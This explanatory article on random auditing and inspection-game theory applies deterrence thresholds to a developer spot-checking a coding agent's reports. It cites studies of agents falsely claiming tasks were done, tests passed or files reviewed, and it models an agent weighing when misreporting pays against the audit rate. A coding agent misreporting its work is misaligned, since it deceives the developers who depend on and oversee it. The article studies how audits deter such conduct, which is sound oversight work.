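# Random Auditing on a Limited Budget: How the Chance of Being Checked Deters False Reports

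## Reports, random checks and the quantities that matter

Random auditing means checking a random sample of reports when the budget is too small to check them all. Tax offices do this with returns, and insurers do it with claims. In each case, the person reporting knows something the auditor does not, and would gain if the auditor believed a false report. The selection is random because someone who knew which reports would go unchecked could lie in those.

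The study of random auditing belongs partly to the economics of law enforcement and partly to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central model is the inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes this as a situation where an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone follows a rule they have an incentive to break.

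### A coding agent and its user

Suppose a developer hands programming tasks to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Over a month the agent returns 200 reports, each to the effect that a task is finished and tested. The developer has time to recheck 20 of them, by rerunning the tests and reading the log of the agent's actions. The agent is the *sender*, the party that reports private information. The developer is the *receiver*, who relies on the report and may check it, and a recheck is an *audit*. (Economists often say "agent" and "principal" instead, which is awkward when the agent is also a program.)

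Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one conversation from the same collection, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the delivery the developer had asked for never happened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and about four in five of those runs ended with a response that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

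A *misreport*, however, is a false report that the sender knows is false and makes for gain. An agent that had simply confused two repositories would also have written "Done". Smyth and colleagues designed their measure to require no inference about intent, so it reliably counts false reports but doesn't show how many of them are misreports.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions, comes closer to separating deliberate false reports from mistakes. Its rubric for severe cases excludes errors for which the agent had some basis, such as a misread test summary, but includes fabrications and claims that the agent's own reasoning recorded as false. In one session, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user, and the agent still wrote and saved a file of the user's "decisions". The study found severe overselling of success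 in 1.8% of the sessions it took from a public dataset. That is far below 37%, but the two figures are hard to compare because the lower one counts only severe cases per session, while the higher one counts any unsupported claim per report.

Whether a false claim of completion is deliberate, a crude habit or a misunderstanding of the task is the puzzle that *Why do models task game* takes up. It matters for auditing because a penalty can discourage a misreport directly, whereas a sender that does not know its report is false has nothing to reconsider. (A penalty might still make it more careful.)

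### The quantities

The last column of this table gives illustrative values for the developer's case. The sender's payoffs are in points and the receiver's costs in minutes of work.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit intensity | q | Probability that the receiver audits a given report | 0.1 |
| Detection power | d | Probability that an audit of a false report exposes it | 0.8 |
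| False-alarm rate | f | Probability that an audit of an honest report wrongly condemns it | 0.02 |
| Gain | V | What the sender wins if the receiver accepts a false report | 10 points |
| Penalty | L | What the sender loses, beyond that gain, if an audit exposes it | 40 points |
| Audit cost | c | What one audit costs the receiver | 15 minutes |
| Harm | H | What an accepted false report costs the receiver | 120 minutes |
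| Audit budget | B | Number of audits available in a period | 20 a month |
| Claims per audit | b | Number of claims that the receiver checks within one audit | 6 |

A sender responds to the audit intensity it expects, which can differ from the true one. In *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory of tax evasion, Agnar Sandmo notes that realistic estimates put the frequency of tax audits well below one in ten, while some data suggest that taxpayers believe the chance of discovery is much higher. A coding agent's expectation, if it has one, would have to come from its instructions or training.

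Yang and colleagues measured d and f for single claims by comparing the alarms of an automatic checker they built, FaithDetector, with human annotations of 2,356 claims. FaithDetector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims (d = 0.87) and about 2% of the faithful ones (f ≈ 0.02). When the same underlying model was given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of the unfaithful ones and 4% of the faithful ones. Detection power therefore depends a good deal on the auditor's method, even when the auditor's raw ability is held fixed.

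Those 2,356 claims came from 409 reports, nearly six per report, so the number of claims checked per audit needs its own symbol, b. If a report contains six claims, one of them false, and an audit checks two at random, it has only a one-in-three chance of checking the false one. So b affects detection power, and B affects audit intensity. The literature does not use these letters consistently. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a study of audits among language-model agents, uses B for the number of claims verified per audit, which is b here.

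When the sender is a program, the gain V might be a reward in training. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a stated accomplishment without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work. The penalty L might be a negative reward or the loss of permission to work unsupervised. A sender whose misreport fails does not get V and also loses L.

Harm is the hardest quantity to measure. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures exclude the user's time between messages. They also cover only the false claims that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may well do more harm.

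### Payoffs and strategies

An *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Take a task that the agent has not finished. If it reports success, an audit exposes it with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and otherwise it collects its gain. The expected payoff is

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 40 = 6 points.

If the agent admits that the task is unfinished, it gains nothing and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.08 points from false alarms. Misreporting has a higher expected payoff, so it is the agent's *best response* to the developer's 20 audits. A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the other side is doing. If the developer had audited every report, misreporting would have had an expected payoff of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30 points, and the best response would have been honesty. The *deterrence threshold* is the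 lowest audit rate at which misreporting no longer has a higher expected payoff than honesty, and it lies between these two rates.

The developer's best response also depends on what the agent does. An audit takes 15 minutes, which are wasted if the agent is always honest. If the agent always misreports, each audit saves 96 minutes on average, which is 0.8 of the 120 minutes of harm.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The developer and the agent have no such equilibrium if each must make a fixed choice. If the developer always audits, the agent reports honestly, so the audits are wasted and the developer does better to stop. Once the audits stop, the agent gains by misreporting, which makes auditing worthwhile again. von Stengel describes the same cycle between an inspector and the party being inspected.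 The players can escape it with *mixed strategies*, in which each chooses at random with set probabilities. For example, the developer might audit each report with probability 0.1, and the agent might misreport on some fraction of its unfinished tasks. This game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the agent still misreports some of the time.

All of this assumes that the developer is free to decide afresh each time. *Commitment* is the receiver's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit rule, even if an audit is no longer worth its cost when the time comes. For example, the developer could set up a script that draws 20 task numbers at random every month and reruns their tests, and keep it running even when it finds nothing for months. Researchers who study inspection games call this inspector leadership, and von Stengel credits the idea to Michael Maschler's work in the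 1960s. Intending to be strict would not count as commitment, because the developer could later change its mind, and an agent that could predict this would ignore the intention.

### Finding false reports and discouraging them

Audits serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. *Detection* means finding false reports that senders have made, and *deterrence* means giving senders a reason not to make false reports.

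A small random audit detects few false reports. If 50 of the 200 reports are false, 20 random audits will include five of them on average and expose four, leaving the other 46 undetected. A developer who cared only about finding false reports would do better to audit the ones that looked suspicious. The deterrent effect is broader because all 200 reports face the same chance of a check before the draw, including the 180 that will not be audited.

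Detection and deterrence also need different measures of success. A deterrence programme that catches no false reports may be working perfectly, but a manager who judged it by the number it caught would be tempted to cut it. If a detection programme catches none, either it has failed or there were none to catch. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified*, notes that much of the mathematics in its field takes illegal behaviour for granted and asks how to maximise the chance of catching it, although inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. The chapter instead asks which inspection strategies deter violations, and studies inspectors who credibly announce their strategy in advance.

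In practice, detection and deterrence differ most clearly in whether the audit needs to be announced. A secret audit detects false reports as well as an open one, and perhaps better, but it cannot deter a sender that does not expect it. Auditing only reports that look doubtful creates another problem, because an agent that learns what looks doubtful can write its false reports in a different style and escape the audit.

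One remedy is a *report-independent floor*, a minimum chance of audit that applies to every report or claim regardless of its content. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines such a floor for models that report which factors drove a decision, and sets aside 10% of the audit budget for it. The developer would then choose two audits a month at random from all 200 reports, giving each a one-in-a-hundred chance of being checked, and could use the other 18 on reports it finds suspicious.

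### A price per audit or a fixed number of audits

"Limited resources" can mean that each audit costs c and the receiver may buy as many as seem worthwhile, or that the receiver can carry out at most B audits. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) reviews examples of both. In many economic models, checking is expensive. In a 2021 model by Estornell and colleagues, an auditor with a limited budget fines people who misstate their characteristics to obtain resources.

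When each check has a price, the receiver can consider each report separately and compare the cost of checking it with the harm the check would prevent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a model of paying someone to do work with the help of a language model, assumes a constant price per check and gives unit tests for code as a case where this is reasonable. In that model, the party that commissions the work pays the whole price and verifies every time, so the price does not affect the other side's choices. In the developer's case, the agent does not pay for audits either, so c can affect its behaviour only by changing how many audits the developer carries out.

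When the number of audits is fixed, auditing one report means not auditing another, so the chance that a given report is checked depends on how many others there are. If the agent's output doubles to 400 reports a month, q falls from 0.1 to 0.05 for a developer limited to 20 audits, while a developer who pays per audit and finds each one worthwhile can double the audits and keep q at 0.1. Timing also matters, because the inspected party in the classic inspection games can count the inspector's visits and knows when none are left.

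In practice, receivers often face both a cost per check and a cap on the number of checks, because reviewers must be paid and have limited hours each week. Most models include only one of these limits, and a result that holds when each check has a cost may fail when the number of checks is fixed.

### Where the ideas came from

The theory of inspection games began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir's survey *Inspection games* (2002). Melvin Dresher's RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), considers how an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events should choose them when the other side may have tampered with the whole collection to hide a violation. In ordinary quality control, nobody arranges the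 defects to avoid the sample. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the problem as a game between a customs inspector, who can work only some of the days, and a smuggler, who picks a day to act.

Economists approached the problem through punishment. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker asked how many resources and how much punishment a society should use to enforce its laws, including tax law. In *Income tax evasion* (1972), Allingham and Sandmo asked how much income a taxpayer will declare when the tax office discovers evasion only with some probability. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend asked what contract two parties will sign when only one of them sees a venture's outcome and proving it to the other is costly.

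In Dresher's model, the inspector has a fixed number of checks, and in Townsend's, the parties face a cost for each check. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, the taxpayer takes the chance of discovery as given, so the only decision to analyse is whether a false report is worth making at that chance.

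## When a random check makes lying unprofitable

With 20 random audits a month, the developer's coding agent did better by misreporting than by being honest. With all 200 reports audited, it did much worse. A few lines of algebra give the deterrence threshold between the two. Assume for now that an audit never condemns an honest report, so honesty has a payoff of 0. A lie fails with probability qd and costs the sender L. Otherwise the sender wins V. The expected payoff of lying is

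(1 − qd)V − qdL = V − qd(V + L),

which is no better than honesty when

qd ≥ V/(V + L).

The agent's gain is 10 points and its penalty 40, so qd has to reach 10/50 = 0.2. Since an audit exposes only 80% of false reports, q has to reach 0.25, which means 50 audits a month. The 20 audits that the developer has time for would deter only lies worth up to about 3.5 points.

The formula leaves out the harm H because the sender weighs only its own gain and loss. H matters to the receiver when deciding whether a lie is worth deterring. A very harmful lie may therefore be easy to deter if the sender gains little from it.

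*EigenAI* (2026) describes a network whose operators run AI models for others and put up a deposit, which they forfeit if a recomputation contradicts their output. The paper gives the expected gain from fraud as (1 − π)G − πS, where π is the chance of a challenge, G the gain and S the forfeited deposit. This is the same expression with different symbols, and it is negative only if π exceeds G/(G + S). The paper argues that it is negative for any reasonable π because verification is cheap compared with the gains from fraud, but the expression doesn't include the cost of verification. Cheap verification helps by making a high π affordable.

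### Keeping the gain, and saving the work

The formula assumes that a caught sender loses the gain from lying. If the sender keeps it, lying has an expected payoff of V − qdL, and the threshold rises to V/L. In Becker's model, a convicted offender likewise keeps the proceeds of the crime but pays the fine. Lin and Zhang (2026) also let cheaters keep the gain in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, which proposes a market where owners of idle graphics processors run AI models for strangers. A worker there can cheat by running a smaller model than the customer paid for, and keeps the savings on electricity even if an audit catches it.

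The table gives both thresholds for three pairs of payoffs, which *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* used in its experiment with language-model agents.

| Gain V | Penalty L | Lowest qd if exposure cancels the gain | Lowest q for this when d = 0.8 | Lowest qd if the sender keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.42 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.83 | None is enough |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

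The difference is partly a matter of definition, since the two formulas agree if "penalty" means everything the sender loses on exposure, including the gain. Confusing them can still waste audits. In the second row, a receiver who wrongly assumed that exposure cancelled the gain would choose a high audit rate and deter nobody.

True and false reports may also cost different amounts to produce. If a true report costs C<sub>T</sub> and a false one C<sub>F</sub>, lying has an expected payoff of V − qd(V + L) − C<sub>F</sub> and honesty has −C<sub>T</sub>, so the threshold becomes

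qd ≥ (V + C<sub>T</sub> − C<sub>F</sub>)/(V + L).

If forging a test log used up 5 more of the coding agent's points than admitting failure, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. If the honest report used up 5 more points instead, the threshold would rise to 0.3. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* includes the points used for each report in its model, but the condition it prints reverses their signs, adding the points for the false report and subtracting those for the true one. This doesn't follow from the payoffs the paper starts with, and it would mean that a lie gets harder to deter as it uses up more points.

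So far the honest sender has not received V, because the task was unfinished and it said so. A sender that could have finished the task can earn V honestly, so lying saves it only the effort of doing the work, s. Lying is then unprofitable when qd ≥ s/(V + L). If the work would have taken the agent effort worth 4 points, the threshold is 4/50 = 0.08, which is exactly what the developer's 20 audits provide. The same audits can therefore be enough to stop an agent from skipping work it could do but far too few to stop it from hiding a failure.

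### Checking some of the claims in a report

Suppose a report makes m claims, k of them false, and the auditor draws b at random and checks each one perfectly. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. Of the C(m, b) possible samples, C(m − k, b) contain only true claims, so the probability of drawing at least one false claim is

1 − C(m − k, b)/C(m, b).

If one of four claims is checked at random, the chance of catching at least one false claim is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 when one claim is false and 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 when two are. Checking two claims raises these chances to 1/2 and 5/6.

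These probabilities replace d in the threshold. With V = 1 and L = 2, qd must reach 1/3. If an audit checks one claim in four and the report contains one false claim, q would have to be 4/3, so even auditing every report would not be enough. If the report contains two false claims, a q of 2/3 is enough. Raising the penalty to 4 lowers the required audit rates to 4/5 for one false claim and 2/5 for two. A sender that can get its whole gain from one false claim therefore has good reason to stop at one, and an audit scheme that deters reports with many false claims may not deter a single well-placed one.

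Imperfect checks further lower the chance of catching a lie. *SEDULity* (2025), a scheme that pays participants for training machine-learning models, verifies only some stages of the training. In one version, checking a dishonestly trained stage exposes it only half the time. If one of four claims were false and an auditor checked one at random with the same reliability, the false claim would escape seven times in eight.

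When a report contains one false claim, qd is proportional to qb, so the receiver can double the number of audits and halve the number of claims checked in each without changing the deterrent. Tax authorities face a related choice between auditing more people and auditing them better. *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, an article in the *Journal of Public Economic Theory*, analyses an authority that wants to maximise revenue and cannot change the fine rate. The strategy that raises the most revenue does not maximise voluntary compliance, and over some range a larger budget lowers compliance. The authority collects fines as well as taxes, so it has less reason than the developer to want everyone to be honest.

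### Fewer audits and heavier penalties

Since the threshold falls as L rises, a receiver can audit less by raising the penalty. If the developer could raise it from 40 points to 115, the existing 20 audits would be enough. At 990 points, two or three audits a month would be enough, taking under 40 minutes in total.

Becker concluded that if offenders are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about expected payoffs, society's losses are smallest when the probability of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is large enough to make up for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the argument in its simplest form. If a fine is below the highest possible one, the government can raise it to the maximum and lower the probability of detection in proportion. Offenders then face the same expected fine and behave as before, but enforcement costs less, so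 a fine below the maximum cannot be the best one.

Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals and punished them harshly. Police and courts cost money, and cutting them back while toughening sentences had no obvious drawback. He also saw that the exchange could fail if judges and juries refused to convict because the punishment seemed too severe. In an audit, similar reluctance would lower d. A developer who knew that a failed audit would shut down a useful agent might give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Severe penalties also fall on any honest sender that an audit wrongly condemns.

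Even in Becker's framework, the best policy lets some offences happen. Polinsky and Shavell count offenders' gains as part of social welfare. The best policy then deters somewhat less than it could, because the last few offences it would prevent help the offender almost as much as they harm others. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society puts any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. A receiver of reports would presumably agree with Stigler. The developer gains nothing from the agent's 10 points, so the cost of auditing is the only reason to tolerate lies.

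### Senders with little to lose

A penalty can't exceed what the sender has, a limit economists call *limited liability*. Becker's exchange of fewer checks for a larger penalty can therefore go no further once L reaches the sender's wealth, deposit or future earnings.

Lin and Zhang build their market around this limit. The market holds back a worker's pay for a period, seven days in their main example, and a worker caught cheating forfeits all the pay still pending. The audit rate needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to this pending pay. Suppose that an audit exposes 90% of cheating and that a worker gains as much by cheating on a job as the job pays. A worker who completes 200 jobs a day then needs an audit on about one job in 1,260, and one who completes 20,000 a day needs an audit on about one in 126,000. Both rates come to roughly one audit every six days, and Lin and Zhang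 double them for safety. Newcomers need more frequent audits because they have almost nothing pending. The market always audits their first job, and because that audit misses 10% of cheating, it also requires a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. A newcomer who completes 200 jobs a day goes through about 16 audits before their pending pay reaches its full level.

If the number of audits is fixed, doubling the output halves q. But if the agent also stands to lose twice as much when caught, the deterrent against lying in each report is as strong as before.

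The arrangement works only if a worker gains little by cheating. Lin and Zhang reason that the cost a worker saves by cheating must be less than the payment, because otherwise honest work would not be profitable. That is true when the gain is saved electricity, but a worker bribed to return a particular false answer could gain thousands of times the payment.

As the gain V grows and the penalty L stays fixed, the threshold V/(V + L) approaches 1. With a penalty of 40 points, the threshold is 0.5 for a gain of 40 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 4,000. If the auditor's accuracy d is 0.8, even auditing every report deters only lies that gain up to 160 points. This limit is Ld/(1 − d), so raising d to 0.9 would raise it to 360 points. Above the limit, the receiver has to improve the audits or reduce the gain from a successful lie.

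Short of that limit, the receiver can get help raising q. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for verifying neural-network computations run by strangers, combines random audits, which users fund through fees, with challenges from volunteers. Volunteers pay for their own checks, and a successful challenge earns them more than it cost. Each result is subject to at most one of the two, so their probabilities add, which raises q without raising the fees.

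The problem of limited liability can also get worse over time. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers operators who lose part of a deposit when an audit exposes them. If the penalty is a share of what remains, each loss makes the next penalty smaller, so the operators with the worst records have the least to fear. The paper proposes raising the penalty rate for operators whose audit history looks suspicious.

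### If every lie costs the same

Heavy penalties have another drawback, which Stigler illustrated with a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take five thousand. Penalizing a worse offence more heavily than a lesser one discourages the worse one, an effect called *marginal deterrence*. A receiver who imposes the maximum penalty for every lie loses this effect. If L is the same for all lies, each extra point of gain raises the expected payoff, (1 − qd)V − qdL, by 1 − qd, so a sender that lies at all will tell the most profitable lie available.

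Stigler noticed another reason for offenders to prefer a few large offences to many small ones. If each offence carries a probability p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. At the developer's qd of 0.08, an agent that tells ten small lies has a 57% chance of being caught by an audit at least once, compared with 8% for an agent that tells one big lie.

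The penalty can instead grow with the gain. *SEDULity* sets its penalty at a fixed multiple of the reward for the task. If L is γ times V, the threshold is 1/(1 + γ) however large the gain, so a multiple of four gives a threshold of 0.2. This suits random audits, because the receiver chooses the audit rate before knowing what an audit will find. Polinsky and Shavell likewise argue that when one probability of detection covers many kinds of violation, as with police patrols and tax audits, penalties should rise with the harm and only the worst violations should get the maximum.

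Scaling penalties to the size of the lie becomes harder when limited liability caps them. Suppose the developer carries out 50 audits a month, so that qd = 0.2, and can impose at most 40 points. If an agent can choose between a lie worth 12 points and one worth 14, and both carry the maximum penalty, it will tell the larger lie, for an expected payoff of 3.2 against 1.6. Cutting the penalty for the smaller lie to 30 points would raise its payoff to 3.6, making it the better choice. But the same cut would have to apply to even smaller lies, or an agent would have reason to tell a bigger lie instead. A lie worth 9 points, which the 40-point penalty deterred, would then be worth telling. Polinsky and Shavell describe this conflict in general terms: penalties low enough to steer offenders towards lesser offences may tempt people who would otherwise have committed none. They also mention that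 putting more effort into detecting the worst offences is a way round it.

### How much to hide, and attitudes to risk

Allingham and Sandmo made the size of the lie the sender's main decision. Their taxpayer has an income of W, declares some of it and hides an amount h. Declared income bears tax at a rate t. If the tax office investigates, the taxpayer pays a higher rate, s, on the hidden part. The taxpayer is left with

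W(1 − t) + th if nobody investigates, and W(1 − t) − (s − t)h if somebody does.

In the terms used above, V is th and L is (s − t)h, so V/(V + L) = t/s. The amount hidden, h, cancels out, so a risk-neutral taxpayer hides everything if the chance of discovery is below t/s and nothing if it is above.

Most people are *risk-averse*, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower expected payoff for more certainty. A risk-averse taxpayer may therefore hide only part of their income. Sandmo's retrospective, *The theory of tax evasion* (2004), compares the decision to choosing an investment portfolio. Declared income is like a safe asset and hidden income is like a risky one with a higher average return, and a cautious investor holds some of each.

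If a taxpayer earns 100 and pays 30% on declared income and 90% on hidden income that the tax office discovers, the ratio of gain to penalty is 1 to 2 and the threshold is 1/3. Economists often represent risk aversion by assuming that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money. On that assumption, the taxpayer hides about 82 if the chance of discovery is 10%, 47 if it is 20% and 12 if it is 30%, and declares everything once it reaches one third. Risk aversion makes the lies smaller, but it does not lower the audit rate that eliminates them. Near the threshold the taxpayer considers hiding very little, and with so little at stake even a cautious person decides by the average gain or loss.

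An all-or-nothing lie is different because the sender cannot make the gamble smaller. For a risk-neutral person who already has 50 points and faces the coding agent's payoffs, 10 points to gain and 40 to lose, the threshold is still 0.2. It drops to about 0.10 if the person's satisfaction is logarithmic in wealth, and rises to about 0.31 if the person enjoys risk and their satisfaction grows with the square of wealth. A program trained to maximise its average reward is probably closest to the risk-neutral case, though its behaviour outside training may not follow any of the three.

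Offenders' attitudes to risk also affect how well a harsher punishment makes up for a lower chance of receiving it. If the punishment rises and its probability falls in proportion, the expected punishment stays the same but the gamble becomes riskier, which deters risk-averse people more and risk-seeking people less. Becker noted that if offenders respond more to certainty than to severity, as judges commonly believed, his theory implies that they like risk. He did not extend his recommendation of a tiny chance of an enormous punishment to such offenders.

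Becker thought the case for rare and severe punishment was even stronger when offenders are risk-averse, while Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine may then be well below the maximum. They disagree about whose losses count. Some people will offend anyway, and a huge fine exposes them to a risk they dislike, which Polinsky and Shavell treat as a loss to society. A huge fine also lowers the revenue from fines, because a smaller expected fine is enough to deter a risk-averse person. A receiver who cares only about getting true reports at the lowest cost can ignore both effects, so Becker's conclusion holds for that receiver, up to the limit of what the sender can lose.

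These calculations hold q fixed while the penalty changes, but a receiver who can choose q may respond to a heavier penalty by auditing less. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the probability of monitoring that deters an agent is the agent's benefit divided by the penalty, so a heavier penalty lowers it. But when the monitor considers only the present and can't commit to keeping up its checks, raising the penalty doesn't change the rate of violations.

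## Whether the receiver can commit to checking

A receiver who audits at the thresholds worked out so far makes lying unprofitable, but may not want to keep auditing that often. The 50 audits a month that deter the coding agent would take the developer 12.5 hours, all spent confirming true reports, so a developer who is free to choose will be tempted to stop.

### The equilibrium without commitment

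In the simplest model, the sender and the receiver each choose without seeing the other's choice. If audits are always accurate and exposing a false report prevents all of its harm, each report has four possible outcomes.

| | Receiver audits | Receiver does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sender misreports | Sender −L, receiver −c | Sender V, receiver −H |
| Sender is honest | Sender 0, receiver −c | Sender 0, receiver 0 |

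As long as an audit costs less than the harm it can prevent, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. In a textbook chapter on mixed strategies, Rasmusen (2005) recommends finding the probabilities by equating payoffs. A player is willing to choose at random only if both options have the same expected payoff, so each side's probability must make the other side indifferent.

Let x be the probability that a report is false. An audit costs the receiver c, and skipping it costs xH on average. These are equal when

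x = c/H.

The sender is indifferent at the deterrence threshold, which with perfect audits is

q = V/(V + L).

At that audit rate, the sender still lies a fraction c/H of the time, because the receiver would stop auditing if the sender lied less often and would audit everything if it lied more often.

The table compares this equilibrium with a binding promise to audit just over the threshold, for V = 1, c = 1 and H = 10.

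| Penalty L | Can the receiver commit? | Reports audited | False reports | Receiver's loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Just over 20% | None | About 0.2 |
| 9 | No | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 9 | Yes | Just over 10% | None | About 0.1 |

With a penalty of 4 and no commitment, the receiver spends 0.2 per report on audits and loses 0.8 per report to the false reports it accepts (0.1 × 0.8 × 10). Auditing every report would cost the same total. The sender gains nothing either, because penalties offset its gains from successful lies on average.

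Raising the penalty to 9 halves the audits but does not change the lying rate. Since the receiver exposes fewer lies, the share of reports that are false and accepted rises from 8% to 9%. Only a receiver who can commit benefits from the heavier penalty.

In the developer's case, an audit takes 15 minutes and saves 96 minutes if the report is false, so without commitment about 16% of reports would be false. Ignoring false alarms, the developer would lose 62.5 hours a month to audits and accepted lies, compared with 12.5 hours for 50 committed audits. An agent that rarely fails could lie about every unfinished task. If it left only 20 of the 200 tasks unfinished, an audit would save an average of 9.6 minutes, less than the 15 minutes it takes, so the developer would have no reason to audit any particular report despite losing 40 hours a month.

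### Do heavier penalties reduce lying?

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved that heavier penalties have no effect on the equilibrium rate of offending in a game between drivers and the police. When fines go up, drivers may speed less for a while, but the police then find fewer offenders and cut their patrols, and speeding returns to its old rate. Tsebelis argued that Becker and other economists had wrongly treated the police like the weather, which doesn't respond to people's decisions. He called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island.

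Rewarding good behaviour has the same effect in his model. If the sender in the example earned 0.5 for every honest report, the audit rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and 10% of reports would still be false.

Real drivers and police officers presumably don't calculate these probabilities. Tsebelis replied that the same equilibrium can arise when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, or when people move towards whatever has recently worked better for them. Rauhut (2015) tested the prediction experimentally in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*.

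The result also depends on who benefits from the penalty. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a game where the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine gives the inspector more reason to check. In the example above, the lying rate would become c/(H + L), or about 7% for a penalty of 4 and 5% for a penalty of 9. The same would apply to a deposit that goes to whoever exposes a fraud, but not to a coding agent's lost reward points, because the developer gains nothing from them.

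*Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) is a published exchange about whether the model was too simple. Bianco thought it should be a repeated game. That objection has merit, because police who expect to meet the same drivers again have a reason to keep patrolling. Adding more drivers would make less difference, because the police would still respond to how many were speeding, even though each driver could reasonably treat the patrol rate as fixed.

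The paradox requires a receiver who notices the lying rate and freely adjusts the number of audits in response. If a budget or a law fixes that number, or if the receiver is slow to react, a heavier penalty deters lying, as Becker described.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) tried another way to restore the effect of penalties. In their model, citizens and inspectors meet at random, and someone who did worse than a peer may copy that peer. If the populations are infinitely large, crime and inspection rise and fall in an endless cycle. The penalty affects the size of the swings, but the average crime rate over a cycle is the same as in the ordinary equilibrium. In smaller populations, chance eventually pushes the cycle to an extreme where all citizens behave alike and so do all inspectors.

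Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime nearly always died out if the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from the crime. Crime was most likely to take over when the penalty was in between. Very large penalties worked because inspectors were slow to stop inspecting, while punished criminals stopped committing crimes almost at once. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again made no difference, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. If crime started below its equilibrium rate, the inspectors soon stopped inspecting and everyone turned to crime.

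These results don't settle the dispute, because they depend on two special features of the model. First, the chance that someone copies a more successful peer is the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest possible gain from switching in either group. A huge penalty for citizens therefore makes inspectors respond more slowly to their own costs, which real inspectors have no obvious reason to do. Second, once crime disappears, it stays gone only because people in the model copy one another and never try anything new.

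### Announcing the audit rate

A receiver who can commit avoids the paradox. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) assumed that the inspector may announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other player has already promised to do its duty, so it can't openly threaten to break its word. Similarly, a coding agent could hardly announce that it would misreport a tenth of its tasks.

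Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader, or Stackelberg leader. Avenhaus and colleagues describe leadership as announcing a strategy and committing to it. Von Stengel shows that the inspector (here, the receiver), as leader, should choose the same inspection rate as in the simultaneous game, and that the other side (the sender) then complies, though in games with several periods it complies only while inspections remain. At exactly that rate, the sender would do equally well by lying. But the receiver could make honesty strictly better by raising the rate a tiny amount, so lying at the announced rate cannot be part of the equilibrium.

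Commitment saves the receiver 0.8 per report and leaves the sender no worse off, since the sender's expected payoff is 0 either way. The saving comes from ending lies that hurt the receiver a lot and gained the sender nothing on average.

However, a committed receiver has more to lose from misjudging the threshold. Suppose it audits 21% of reports because it believes that a lie is worth 1 to the sender, when the true figure is 1.2. The threshold is then 23%, and a sender with the opportunity would lie every time. The receiver would lose 8.1 per report, eight times as much as with no commitment, though it would discover the mistake quickly because every audit would expose a lie. It can guard against such errors by auditing well above its estimated threshold. Auditing 30% of reports instead of 21% would add only 0.09 per report to its auditing expense.

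### Making the promise credible

Publishing the audit rule lets outsiders notice when the receiver breaks it, but a sender with few reports will struggle to detect a broken promise. If the receiver promises to audit 20% of reports, a sender with 200 reports should see about 40 audits and would have good reason to be suspicious if it saw only 20. A sender with 20 reports should see about four audits, but it would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time even if the receiver kept its promise.

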